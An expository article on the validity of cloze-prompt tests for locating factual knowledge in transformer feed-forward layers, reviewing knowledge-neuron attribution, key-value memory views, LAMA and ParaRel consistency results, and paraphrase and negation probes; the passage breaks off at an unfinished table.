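# The validity of prompt-based tests for locating factual recall in transformer feed-forward layers

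## Facts, fill-in-the-blank prompts and feed-forward layers

Large language models complete many factual sentences correctly. Given "The capital of Ireland is", a model will usually continue with "Dublin". It learned this fact in training, which adjusts millions or billions of numerical parameters (the weights) until the model predicts text well. Since about 2020, researchers have tried to find out which weights are responsible for which facts. Many concluded that facts are stored in the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the weights in a transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. Their evidence comes mostly from prompts like the one about Ireland. They measure or alter the model's internals while it processes the prompt, and track its prediction of "Dublin". Critics doubt that such experiments can show where a fact is stored. Much of the dispute concerns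 what happens when researchers reword the prompt or replace it with one that needs no fact.

### Triples and prompts

Researchers in this field write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. The example used throughout is (Ireland, capital, Dublin), from *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021). Because models take text as input, researchers turn the triple into a cloze prompt, a sentence with the object missing, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) produced such prompts in bulk by writing one template per relation, for instance "[S] was born in [O]", and filling in the subjects. They also defined a model as knowing a fact if it correctly predicts the missing object, and later work adopted this definition.

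A triple has no fixed wording, so it can be tested with different prompts, such as "Ireland's capital is" and "The city that serves as the capital of Ireland is". A model may not process these prompts the same way. Every experiment described below observes a model on particular prompts, but most of the conclusions are about triples.

### What happens inside the model

A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 30,000 entries in the model BERT). It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each block adds its output to the vector it received:

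new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

The running vector at a token position is called the residual stream. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) credits *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) with the view that this stream is the main channel through the network, which every block reads from and writes to. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the vector at one position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The model predicts "Dublin" if that token has the highest probability.

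Attention is the only part of the transformer that moves information between positions. It lets the vector at "is" take in information from the vector at "Ireland". The feed-forward layer works on one position at a time, so it can use information from other positions only after attention has brought it in.

Studies of factual recall use two families of models, which differ in which positions attention can draw on. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT by selecting 15% of the tokens, replacing most of them with a mask marker, and having the model predict the originals from the words on both sides. To query a masked model, researchers put the marker where the answer, such as "Dublin", belongs and read the prediction at that position. In GPT models, each position draws only on itself and earlier positions, and researchers read the answer at the last token of the prompt.

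Because of the left-to-right rule, even a trivial rewording of a prompt can change what a given component of a GPT model could be doing at a given token. In "The capital of Ireland is", the vector at "Ireland" can already reflect the words "The capital of". In "Ireland's capital is", "Ireland" comes first, so its vector cannot depend on the relation. A feed-forward layer at that position therefore cannot be looking up the capital specifically. At most, it can add various information about Ireland, from which later positions select.

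### The feed-forward layer as a memory

Leaving out small constant terms, the feed-forward layer computes

FFN(x) = W_down f(W_up x)

Here x is the residual stream vector (usually after a rescaling step), W_up is a matrix that expands it, f is a non-linear function applied to each number separately, and W_down is a matrix that shrinks the result back to the original size. In the base version of BERT, x has 768 entries and the expanded vector has 3,072, each of which is a neuron. The model has 12 layers, so it has 36,864 neurons.

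Every neuron has an input vector u (its row of W_up) and an output vector v (its column of W_down), so the formula is also a sum over neurons:

FFN(x) = f(u₁·x) v₁ + f(u₂·x) v₂ + …

A neuron compares x with its input vector, and the closer the match, the more of its output vector it adds to the residual stream. This looks like a lookup table with soft matching. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) called the input vectors keys and the output vectors values. They pointed out that the formula is almost the same as that of an earlier design, the neural memory, which differs only in forcing the match scores to sum to one. They also noted that feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters. If a model's facts are somewhere in its weights, most of the places they could be are in these layers, so the idea that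 the layers act as memories is somewhat plausible even before any experiment.

The sum holds for any two-layer network of this form, including one with random weights, so it doesn't prove that the layers store facts. Determining what the keys respond to and what the values promote requires empirical study, which Geva and colleagues went on to do.

"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" examined a 16-layer left-to-right transformer with 65,536 neurons, trained on Wikipedia text. The researchers picked 10 neurons at random from each layer, 160 in all. They measured each neuron's activation on every training sentence, cut off after each successive word, and kept the 25 fragments that activated it most. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, with an average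 of 3.6, and 65% to 80% of the fragments fitted at least one pattern.

For example, a neuron in layer 1 responded to fragments ending in "substitutes", one in layer 6 to military text ending in "base" or "bases", one in layer 13 to fragments ending in a time range, and one in layer 16 to text about television shows. Layers 1 to 9 mostly had surface patterns, such as a shared last word, while layers 10 to 16 had more patterns of topic or meaning. Consistent with this, removing the last word of a fragment weakened the neurons' response less in the upper layers than in the lower ones.

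On the output side, Geva and colleagues multiplied each neuron's output vector by the model's output matrix to find the token it promoted most, then compared that token with the word that followed the neuron's strongest fragment. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. Agreement rose from layer 11, reaching 3.5%, which is small but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. One layer-15 neuron promoted "part", and "part" followed 92% of its 50 strongest fragments, as in "owing in large part".

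The study neither found stored facts nor ruled them out. None of the published examples is a fact like Ireland's capital. The nearest is a layer-10 neuron that responded to a "part of" relation without any particular subject. Its triggers included a member of a sports team, a member of an Indian delegation and *Toy Story* on a list of films. But the study sampled only 160 neurons, about a quarter of one percent of the total, so it would very probably have missed one devoted to Dublin. It also measured what neurons respond to, and did not switch any off to see whether the model's answers changed.

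Dai and colleagues later hypothesised that feed-forward memories store factual knowledge and that a few "knowledge neurons" express each fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) describe the resulting view that feed-forward weights act as key-value memories that support factual association. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) trace this history and dispute its conclusion. They argue that the weights hold "token expression patterns", which do not amount to knowledge.

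A fair reply to that objection is that "The capital of Ireland is" followed by "Dublin" is itself a text pattern to a left-to-right model, and a fact in a language model may be only a large family of such patterns. But then the patterns in the family have to be consistent with each other. Someone who knows that Ottawa is the capital of Canada also knows that Canada's capital is Ottawa, and Niu and colleagues ask for the same from a model. If separate weights handle each phrasing, it is hard to say that any one set of weights holds the fact.

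### One neuron or the whole layer

"Key-value memory" has two meanings in this literature. In the per-neuron reading of Geva and colleagues, each neuron is one entry with its own key and value. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) adopts a per-layer reading and states that it differs from the per-neuron one. In the per-layer reading, the key is the entire vector of neuron activations, k = f(W_up x), and the value is the output of W_down, v = W_down k. The memory is the whole matrix W_down, and the paper's editing method, ROME, rewrites a fact by changing one such matrix. An old result about linear associative memories shows that a single matrix W can store many key-value pairs. If the keys are the columns of a matrix K and the values are the columns of V, W is chosen to make WK as close as possible to V. With 3,072 neurons, W can map up to 3,072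 linearly independent keys to any values exactly, and more than that approximately.

On this reading, several hundred neurons might together produce "Dublin" even though none of them promotes it alone. Geva and colleagues found that this kind of combination is common. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the token that the whole layer promoted most was not the top token of any of its neurons.

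Failure to find a Dublin neuron is evidence against the per-neuron reading but not the per-layer reading. The per-layer reading is harder to refute because any matrix maps some keys to some values. Benz and colleagues note that a layer has infinitely many keys under this reading. It becomes a claim about facts only when someone identifies which activation vector represents Ireland and shows that the model uses it that way across prompts.

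### Four claims about a fact

When someone writes that a layer "stores" the capital of Ireland, they may mean any of four things. Each needs its own evidence.

- The model produces the answer. To check this, run the prompt and see whether "Dublin" comes out on top. This concerns the model's output and has no bearing on where anything is.
- A component influences the answer to this prompt. This is the influence claim. It calls for an intervention: set some neurons to zero, or replace a layer's output with its output from another run, and see whether the probability of "Dublin" moves. Causal tracing, which restores internal states after damaging the subject's tokens, is a test of this type.
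- The component's weights hold the fact, whichever wording asks for it. This is the storage claim. It requires at least that the component matter for the paraphrases too, and that a change to its weights carry over to them.
- The component holds this fact and little else. Here the relevant observations come from other prompts. If zeroing the neurons also spoils "The capital of France is", or the choice between "this" and "these", they are not specific to Ireland's capital.

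Influence across paraphrases is necessary for storage in a single component but not sufficient. For example, setting the output matrix, which turns the final vector into token probabilities, to zero makes "Dublin" lose its lead under every wording of the prompt. The matrix therefore passes the influence test, yet nobody would take that as evidence that it stores the capital of Ireland, because the same damage removes every other answer as well. Detecting this difference requires prompts about other things.

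Intervening on a component also does not show that it is the only one that could produce the answer. Hase and colleagues point out that changing a model's answer by editing one component does not show whether editing a different one would have worked as well. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the same point in terms of causal inference in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. Observing that a neuron is active when the model answers correctly supports a claim of association, while intervening supports a claim about the intervention's average effect over the prompts tested. Calling the component *the* mechanism requires ruling out other routes to the same answer, which neither kind of evidence does by itself.

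In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers on the internal workings of models, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. They blame unsettled terminology more than unreliable findings. The figure is rough because it depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes". The verb "stores" is similarly open to interpretation.

### Validity

A test is valid if it measures what its users say it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers wanted to test for things no one can inspect directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark measured its intended target. One of its recommendations is to measure the phenomenon and only the phenomenon.

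Tests for locating a fact face the same problem. Researchers can read every weight of an open model, but no weight is labelled with a fact, so they have to infer storage from behaviour, much as psychologists infer personality from answers to a questionnaire. Repeating the measurement does not show that the inference is correct. A procedure might pick out the same four neurons for "The capital of Ireland is" on every run, even if those neurons only favour the name of a city after "is".

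Psychologists check a test in two ways that work well for prompt-based tests too. Its results should agree with those of other tests for the same thing, and they should not agree with those of tests for something different. Researchers can make the first check with paraphrases. The neurons identified using "The capital of Ireland is" should also be identified using "Ireland's capital is". They can make the second check with control prompts, such as "My favourite city is", which can be completed with the name of a city without any knowledge of Ireland. If the same neurons matter just as much for that prompt, the procedure has found something other than the fact.

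## What a correct answer to a prompt shows

Researchers who try to locate a fact in a model first run many prompts and keep the ones the model completes correctly. They then look inside the model as it processes those prompts. Selecting prompts by output alone can go wrong in two ways. The model may answer "Dublin" for some reason other than having learned the capital of Ireland, and then even a perfect localisation method will find the source of that other reason. Or the model may have learned the capital but still get the particular prompt wrong, so the researchers exclude the fact from the study.

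Most measurements of the first error come from BERT, which has 110 million parameters in its base version and 340 million in its large one. Current models complete far more of these prompts correctly, so the measurements are out of date as a record of what language models can do. But early localisation work, including Dai and colleagues' study of knowledge neurons, used BERT and models of a similar age, so the errors are directly relevant to it.

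### LAMA

Petroni and colleagues used a benchmark called LAMA (Language Model Analysis) to measure how many facts a model can produce. LAMA combines four sources. The largest, T-REx, has 34,039 facts from the database Wikidata, covering 41 relations such as a country's capital or a product's manufacturer. Google-RE adds 5,527 facts about where and when people were born and where they died. The rest are common-sense statements from ConceptNet ("Birds have feathers") and 305 quiz questions that the researchers rewrote as cloze prompts.

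The answer to every LAMA prompt is a single token. Petroni and colleagues left out longer answers because generating several tokens adds settings that affect the result. They also had all models choose from the same list of about 21,000 tokens, since a longer list makes it harder to rank the right one first. A model gets a point only if the right token comes first, and its score is the average over relations. Where a prompt has several right answers, such as the countries with which Kenya has diplomatic relations, they removed all but the one being tested before ranking.

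The results on T-REx vary a lot with the type of relation:

| Type of relation | Facts | Always giving the most common answer | BERT-large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-to-one (e.g. capital of) | 937 | 1.8% | 74.5% |
| Many-to-one | 20,006 | 23.9% | 34.2% |
| Many-to-many | 13,096 | 22.0% | 24.3% |
| All | 34,039 | 22.0% | 32.3% |

Petroni and colleagues were impressed by BERT-large's overall score of 32.3%, because a conventional system that extracted facts from the relevant Wikipedia sentences, with generous help in matching names, reached only 33.8%. But a program that ignored the subject and gave the most common answer for each relation would score 22.0% (third column). BERT-large is ahead of that program by only about ten points overall, and by two on many-to-many relations.

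Capitals are harder than most facts to get right by chance, and BERT-large correctly answered three quarters of the prompts about one-to-one facts, such as capitals. A correct answer to the standard example of Ireland and Dublin is therefore stronger evidence of recall than most correct answers, and conclusions drawn from it may not apply to birthplaces or employers.

BERT-large's wrong answers were usually of the right type. For the birthplace of Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, it ranked Rome just ahead of the correct answer, Florence, with Naples, Milan and Bologna next. Someone who had never heard of Conti could guess those cities from his name. Petroni and colleagues warned that a model may score well only because it has learned which subjects and objects tend to occur together.

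### One fact, several prompts

LAMA has one template per relation. Petroni and colleagues noticed that other templates sometimes did better or worse, so they argued that their scores were a lower bound on what the models know. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2019), Jiang, Xu and colleagues tried to raise that bound with better prompts. They searched Wikipedia for sentences containing both the subject and the object of a known fact and used the words connecting them as prompts. They also paraphrased existing prompts by translating them into German and back. Then they used a separate set of facts to pick the best prompt for each relation, or to weight the predictions from many prompts.

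The best single prompts raised BERT-large's accuracy on T-REx from 32.3% to 39.4%, and a weighted combination of prompts raised it to 43.9%. For BERT-base, accuracy rose from 31.1% to 34.1% with the best single prompts and to 39.6% with the combination. Some of these gains came from tiny changes in wording, such as replacing "plays in [Y] position" with "plays at [Y] position", which raised accuracy on that relation by 23.2 points. A larger change, from "[X] is affiliated with the [Y] religion" to "[X] who converted to [Y]", raised accuracy on its relation by 60 points.

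Jiang and colleagues also calculated a score that counts a fact as known if any prompt produces the right answer, and BERT-large scored 56.1%. This isn't a reliable measure of how much the model knows, because they used dozens of prompts per relation, and each one gave the model another chance to hit the right answer by accident.

Automatically generated prompts also don't always mean the same thing. For example, someone can belong to a religion without having converted to it. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, had experts write and check the paraphrases instead. Their dataset, ParaRel, has 328 patterns for 38 relations, with 2 to 20 patterns per relation. Graduate students who were shown pairs of these patterns agreed in 95.5% of cases that they were paraphrases.

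ParaRel's main measure is consistency. If a relation has n patterns, every subject yields n(n − 1)/2 pairs of prompts, and

consistency = pairs with the same predicted answer / all pairs

taken over all subjects. For example, BERT-large named Nissan as the producer of the Nissan Livina Geniss when the prompt used "is produced by". With "is created by" and "created by" it answered Renault. One of the three pairs agrees, so consistency on these patterns is a third, and the pair that agrees is wrong. For the birthplace of Adriaan Pauw it gave Amsterdam (which is correct), Madagascar and Luxembourg, so no pair agrees.

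Elazar and colleagues calculated consistency only for the 31 relations where each subject has a single right answer, and they limited the model's choice to the objects that occur with the relation. The short list of candidates makes the task easier than LAMA, but BERT-large's average consistency was still 61.1%, ranging from 92% for "capital of" to 44% for "owned by". *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) keeps both restrictions in ParaRel*, its revised version of the dataset.

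The share of facts that BERT-large counts as knowing depends on which wordings it must answer correctly. It answered 48.1% correctly with LAMA's original wording, 65.7% with at least one wording, and 29.5% with every wording. A localisation study that selects facts with a single prompt uses the first criterion. By these averages, the model would answer only about six in ten of the selected facts correctly with every wording.

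Consistency alone isn't evidence of knowledge either. A model that always gave the most common answer would be 100% consistent but 23.1% accurate. BERT-large was also perfectly consistent in wrongly attributing Yahoo! Messenger to Microsoft.

The same answer does not imply the same internal state. Elazar and colleagues compared BERT-large's final-layer vectors at the position of the missing word for prompts about capitals, which the model answers very consistently across paraphrases. The vectors grouped mostly by wording and only occasionally by country. Vectors can differ in many ways that don't affect the prediction, so this is not evidence that each wording draws on a different store. But it does mean that a researcher who has checked the answers to the paraphrases still has to check where the fact is recalled.

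### Right answers that don't require the fact

A model can answer some prompts correctly from the name alone. BERT-base correctly gave French as the language of the actor Jean Marais, but gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019, *E-BERT*).

Poerner and colleagues tested how much BERT's score on LAMA depends on clues in the subject's name by deleting two kinds of question. They first removed questions whose answer is part of the name, such as who produces the Fiat Multipla. These made up 12% of all the facts and 81% of those about manufacturers. Then, for relations such as native language and birthplace, they prompted BERT with statements like "Jean is a common name in the following language" and removed the fact if the right answer was among BERT's top three for either the first or the last name. On T-REx and Google-RE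 together, accuracy fell from 29.2% to 20.2% for BERT-base and from 30.6% to 23.0% for BERT-large.

BERT's score more likely dropped because the model had relied on the spelling of names than because the remaining questions are harder. Poerner and colleagues also ran a version of BERT-base in which they replaced the subject's name with a vector learned separately from Wikipedia, so that the model never saw the spelling. That version's score fell only from 29.1% to 28.2%. BERT may still have learned some of the deleted facts. It could have learned both that Jean Marais spoke French and that Jean is a French name, and a correct answer doesn't show which one it used.

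The template is a second source of lucky answers. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduces WIKI-UNI, a counterpart to LAMA that has the same relations but in which every answer to a relation occurs equally often. The five most common answers cover 48% of the facts in an average relation in LAMA and 8% in WIKI-UNI. The distribution of BERT-large's predictions changed much less. Its five most common predictions covered 58% of the prompts in LAMA and 52% in WIKI-UNI, and its accuracy fell from 30.4% to 16.5%.

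Cao and colleagues then hid the subject as well, giving the model "[MASK] was born in [MASK]" and reading its prediction for the second gap. In more than half of the relations, the distribution of predictions had a correlation above 0.6 with the distribution when the subject was present. They call this guided guessing, in which the template largely determines the prediction and the subject adjusts it.

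This also casts doubt on the gains from better prompts. For the relation "work location", the mined prompt "[X] was born in [Y]" scored 40.3% and the manual prompt "[X] used to work in [Y]" scored 11.0%, although only the manual one is about work. Without a subject, the model's predictions for the mined prompt are much closer to the answers in LAMA than its predictions for the manual prompt. Cao and colleagues conclude that the better prompts fit the dataset and don't retrieve more knowledge.

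Fitting the common answers probably explains a good part of the gain, but not all of it. Jiang and colleagues also reported a score that gives every distinct answer equal weight, so favouring common answers does little to raise it. BERT-large still improved by 5.0 points on this score, compared with 11.6 on the ordinary one.

BERT-large still uses the subject on WIKI-UNI, even though its accuracy falls from 30.4% to 16.5%. Always giving the same answer would score at most 1.7% there on average, so nearly all of the 16.5% must depend on the subject. Some of those correct answers will come from reasoning from names, and some of the fall may reflect rarer answers.

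### Subtracting the template

The subject-free prompt can also be used to check individual facts. Suppose a model tends to answer "London" whenever the template is "[X] was born in [Y]". The probabilities below are invented for illustration:

| Subject | London | Paris | Dublin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden | 20% | 8% | 1% |
| Charlie Chaplin (born in London) | 22% | 8% | 1% |
| Oscar Wilde (born in Dublin) | 18% | 8% | 12% |

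By LAMA's rule the model knows where Chaplin was born and doesn't know where Wilde was born, because "London" comes first for both. Now subtract the baseline, using natural logarithms so that the difference reflects how many times likelier the subject makes the answer:

gain = log P(answer | subject and template) − log P(answer | template)

For Chaplin and London the gain is log 0.22 − log 0.20, or about 0.10. For Wilde and Dublin it is log 0.12 − log 0.01, or about 2.48. Adding Chaplin's name barely changed the probability of London, while adding Wilde's made Dublin twelve times as likely. There is therefore much better evidence that the model has learned Wilde's birthplace than Chaplin's, even though it got the Wilde question wrong.

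A localisation study that keeps only the prompts the model answers correctly would include Chaplin and exclude Wilde. If the researchers then switched off some neurons that favour "London" after "born in", the probability of the correct answer would fall, and they might report that they had found where the model stores Chaplin's birthplace.

The gain is limited when the answer is already likely without the subject. An answer that starts at 20% can become at most five times likelier, so even if the model gave the correct answer for Chaplin a probability of 95%, his gain would be 1.56, lower than Wilde's. It's best to use the gain and the raw probability together. A prompt with a hidden subject is also an odd input, and averaging the predictions over many real subjects may give a fairer baseline. Neither baseline removes the effect of guessing from a name. "Jean Marais" would make "French"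 much likelier even if the model had learned nothing about him. Some later studies therefore sort prompts by the likely reason for the answer before looking inside the model.

### Negated and misprimed prompts

A model that has learned that Toyota owns Lexus should respond differently to "Lexus is owned by" and "Lexus is not owned by". In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) inserted a negation into every LAMA template. BERT-large passed on Lexus, changing its answer from Toyota to Ferrari. But across the many-to-one relations in T-REx, it gave the same first answer to both prompts 45.0% of the time. For example, it completed both "Anatoly Alexine was born in the city of" and "Anatoly Alexine was not born in the city of" with "Moscow".

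The results are again better for capitals. The overlap for one-to-one relations was 22.7%, and the top predictions after "The capital of X is not" were sensible continuations such as "known" and "listed".

In a second experiment, Kassner and Schütze took prompts that BERT-large had answered correctly and put a wrong word in front, as in "Microsoft? Lexus is owned by". The model then answered "Microsoft". On many-to-one relations, accuracy fell from 100% by 59.9 points when the inserted word was a wrong answer that the model already ranked highly, and by 22.1 points when the word was random. With twenty neutral sentences between the highly ranked word and the prompt, accuracy still fell by 41.2 points.

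Kassner and Schütze see this as closer to shallow pattern matching than to recall of facts. The negation results partly support their view, since they show that BERT can produce an answer because it is associated with the subject, without accounting for what the sentence means. The misprimes are weaker evidence. They show that another word can easily displace a correct answer, but a model that has learned the fact could still give too much weight to a recent word in the prompt.

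### Wrong answers about facts the model has learned

For the opposite error there is evidence from much newer models. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tried to separate encoding (the model has the fact in some form) from recall (it can produce the fact when asked). Their definitions rely only on the model's answers:

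- A model encodes a fact if it can supply it in the original context. The researchers give it the Wikipedia text up to the answer, about a hundred words, and have it either continue the sentence or answer a question about it. Success on one of these two tasks is enough.
- A model knows a fact if it correctly answers all four of a set of questions without that context. Two are direct ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?") and two are reversed ("Which band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?"), each in two phrasings.

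The model answers each question eight times and passes if more than half of the gradable answers are right. In the encoding test, Calderon and colleagues don't allow "thinking" (text the model generates before its answer), because the model might work the answer out. They run the four questions both with and without thinking.

The strongest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26% to 34% of them without thinking. Increasing model size mostly improved encoding. The share of facts not encoded fell from 85% in the Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters to 23% in the one with 27 billion, while recall failures became a larger share of the errors.

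Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from how the two are defined. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others. It will answer at least one of two questions correctly 99% of the time, but all four only 66% of the time. This looks much like the published result, even though no question is harder than another. Real outcomes aren't independent, so the effect will be smaller, but the published figures still shouldn't be read as the share of facts that are stored but can't be recalled.

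Comparisons are more convincing when they apply the same rule to both sides. Of the facts it encoded, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% when questions were direct and 74% when they were reversed. When the researchers offered multiple-choice answers, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, so the models could often recognise an answer they failed to produce.

Thinking reduced recall failures in the strongest models to 11–12% of facts. It let models trained to think answer correctly on 40% to 65% of the facts that they encoded but failed to recall without thinking, and on only 5% to 20% of those they didn't encode. Since the questions take a single step, Calderon and colleagues infer that thinking mainly helps the model retrieve the fact, and that the model rarely deduces the answer from other facts.

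This limits localisation studies, which usually examine a single pass through the network at the end of a short prompt. They leave out facts that the model can recall only after thinking, and the facts they keep will tend to be popular ones. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most-visited Wikipedia pages and 63.3% of those from the least-visited.

If a model completes a sentence only when the prompt includes a hundred words of the original article, it might have learned that passage without having the fact in a form that other prompts can use. Calderon and colleagues suggest that recall gets harder as the question differs more from the training text that contained the fact. This is hard to confirm when the training data are secret, but researchers can test it by training a model on invented facts, each stated in only one wording.

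### Phrasing and a competing answer

Calderon and colleagues compared questions that closely followed the Wikipedia text with more natural versions, and found no significant effect of rewording alone in any of 104 statistical tests. These results do not necessarily mean that modern models have lost BERT's sensitivity to wording.

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, found the reverse in a different setting. They repeated and extended a 2023 experiment by Yu, Merullo and Pavlick that puts a false statement before the question, as in "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". The model can answer with the city it memorised or the one in the prompt. They tested 31 models, from GPT-2 to Qwen3 and Ministral 3, with five phrasings of the question and 2,000 prompts for each combination.

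Qwen3-14B favoured the memorised capital in 0.0% of cases with the question-and-answer wording above. The rate rose to 71.0% when "The capital of Poland is" replaced the question, and to 95.0% with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". This 95-point difference was the largest, but the other recent families also had models whose rates changed by more than 80 points. An inability to recall the capitals doesn't explain the low rates, because every model with at least 1.4 billion parameters completed 85% or more of the prompts about capitals correctly when there was no false statement.

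The two studies are compatible. A false statement in a prompt introduces a second possible answer, and phrasing can affect which answer the model gives without affecting whether it has learned the capital. Calderon and colleagues' prompts contained no competing answer. They also compared overall distributions of scores, which can stay the same while answers about individual facts switch between right and wrong.

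The Qwen3 result shows that, in localisation studies, a wrong answer does not necessarily mean that the model lacks the fact. The same weights gave nearly opposite results on the same set of capitals, so a researcher who had used only the question-and-answer wording would have found almost nothing to locate. The four older GPT-2 models were less sensitive to wording, and their scores changed by only 6.6 to 16.4 points. Researchers may therefore need to recheck an experiment that looked robust to phrasing on GPT-2 before applying its conclusions to a recent model.

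## Attribution scores and knowledge neurons

Once a model answers a prompt correctly, researchers can try to identify which of its neurons produced the answer. The best-known procedure comes from Dai and colleagues, who called the neurons it selects "knowledge neurons". For Ireland's capital, it selected two of BERT-base's 36,864 neurons, one in layer 9 and one in layer 10. A neuron can pass the procedure's tests for reasons other than storing the fact, so this result doesn't establish that the fact is stored in those two neurons.

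### Scoring a neuron

The procedure looks only at the masked position, where BERT predicts the answer. Suppose a neuron has activation a at that position when BERT processes "The capital of Ireland is [MASK]". Let P(z) be the probability of "Dublin" if the researchers set this neuron's activation to z. The neuron's attribution score is

score = a × ∫₀¹ P′(αa) dα

Here P′ is the gradient, the rate at which the probability changes as the activation changes. As α goes from 0 to 1, the activation grows from zero to its actual value, and the integral gives the average gradient along the way. Dai and colleagues took this technique, integrated gradients, from a 2017 paper by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan. They approximate the integral with 20 steps:

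score ≈ (a/20) × [P′(a/20) + P′(2a/20) + … + P′(20a/20)]

The score averages gradients over 20 steps because the gradient at the actual activation, a, can be misleading. For example, if a is 4, the probability of "Dublin" might rise steadily from 10% to 60% as the activation grows from 0 to 2, then stay at 60%. The gradient at 4 is zero, which suggests that the neuron has no effect. But ten of the 20 steps fall on the slope, where the gradient is 0.25, so the score is (4/20) × 10 × 0.25 = 0.5. This matches the 50 percentage points that the neuron adds.

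The match is expected because integrating a gradient recovers the total change. The formula as written therefore gives P(a) − P(0), which is how far the answer's probability would fall if the researchers switched off that neuron alone. In practice the scores must be less exact. Treating every neuron separately would take 36,864 × 20 gradient calculations per prompt, or about 6.6 million for a fact with nine prompts, but Dai and colleagues report an average of 13.3 seconds for such a fact, so they must have scaled many neurons at once. In that case, only the sum of those neurons' scores has to match the effect of switching them all off, and each individual score is an estimate of that neuron's share.

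A high attribution score is evidence that a neuron influences the model's output on one prompt. The remaining steps are meant to show that the neuron is linked to the fact itself and not just to that prompt.

### Choosing the neurons

The full procedure for a fact is:

1. Collect several paraphrases. Dai and colleagues used the templates in ParaRel and dropped relations with fewer than four. This left 34 relations with 8.63 templates on average, and 27,738 facts.
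2. Score the neurons on each prompt.
3. For each prompt, keep the neurons that score more than 0.2 times the highest score.
4. Keep only the neurons that pass on more than 70% of the prompts.
5. For each relation, raise or lower the 70% threshold in steps of five points until the average number of neurons per fact is between two and five.

The last step fixes in advance roughly how many neurons the method finds per fact. Dai and colleagues found an average of 4.13 knowledge neurons per fact, but this doesn't show how compactly BERT stores facts, because they would have kept adjusting the threshold if the average had been 40. The cut-off in step 3 is relative, so as long as any neuron has a positive score, at least one will pass on every prompt, even if no single neuron has much effect.

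For comparison, Dai and colleagues ran the same steps with a simpler score, the neuron's activation:

| | Attribution score | Activation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the answer's probability when set to zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change in the answer's probability when doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |

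The neurons selected for their activation have little effect on the answer, and nearly half of them are shared even between facts with different relations. Neurons with high attribution scores are much more specific to individual facts and affect the answer much more. Most of them are in BERT's top layers.

### How much the neurons influence the answer

The changes in the last two rows are relative. If "Dublin" starts at 60%, a fall of 29.03% takes it to 42.6%. Suppose the runner-up, "Belfast", starts at 10%. Even if "Belfast" gained all of the 17.4 points that "Dublin" lost, it would reach only 27.4%, and the model would still answer "Dublin". In general, the top answer stays on top after a fall of this size as long as the runner-up started with less than about 42% of the top answer's probability.

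Dai and colleagues don't report how often switching off the neurons changed the model's answer. Averaging relative changes also gives a fall from 0.1% to 0.07% about as much weight as one from 60% to 42.6%.

Switching off the selected neurons is a good check on the attribution scores, but it gives only weak evidence that those neurons store the fact. The procedure selects neurons because they seem to raise the probability of the answer, and switching them off confirms that they do. Dai and colleagues measured only the probability of the correct answer for the fact being tested, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same neurons also raise the probability of the correct answer to an unrelated prompt such as "The capital of France is".

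"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" examines side effects in two attempts to edit BERT. The first tried to replace one answer with another of the same type, using ten facts that BERT had learned for each relation. It left out neurons shared by 10% or more of the relation's facts, and changed the output vectors of the remaining neurons by subtracting the vector for the old answer word and adding eight times the vector for the new one. BERT changed its answer for 48.5% of the facts and gave the intended new answer for 34.4%. With the same number of random neurons, the rates were 4.7% and 0.0%.

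This clearly beats chance, but random neurons are an easy control. Most of them are barely active on any given prompt, so changing their output vectors has almost no effect. A more informative control would be to edit neurons that are just as active on the prompt but have low attribution scores. And since the edit writes the new answer word directly into the neuron's output, its success shows that the neuron can change which word the model predicts, but not that it stored the old fact.

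In the second attempt, Dai and colleagues tried to erase whole relations. For each of four relations they took the 20 neurons that appeared most often among its facts and set their output vectors to zero. They measured the result in perplexity, which is the inverse of the probability that the model gives to the right word, averaged geometrically. A perplexity of 100 corresponds to a typical probability of 1%. The third column below makes this conversion, on the assumption that they calculated perplexity on the answer word:

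| Erased relation | Perplexity before → after | Typical probability of the answer | Change in perplexity on other relations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
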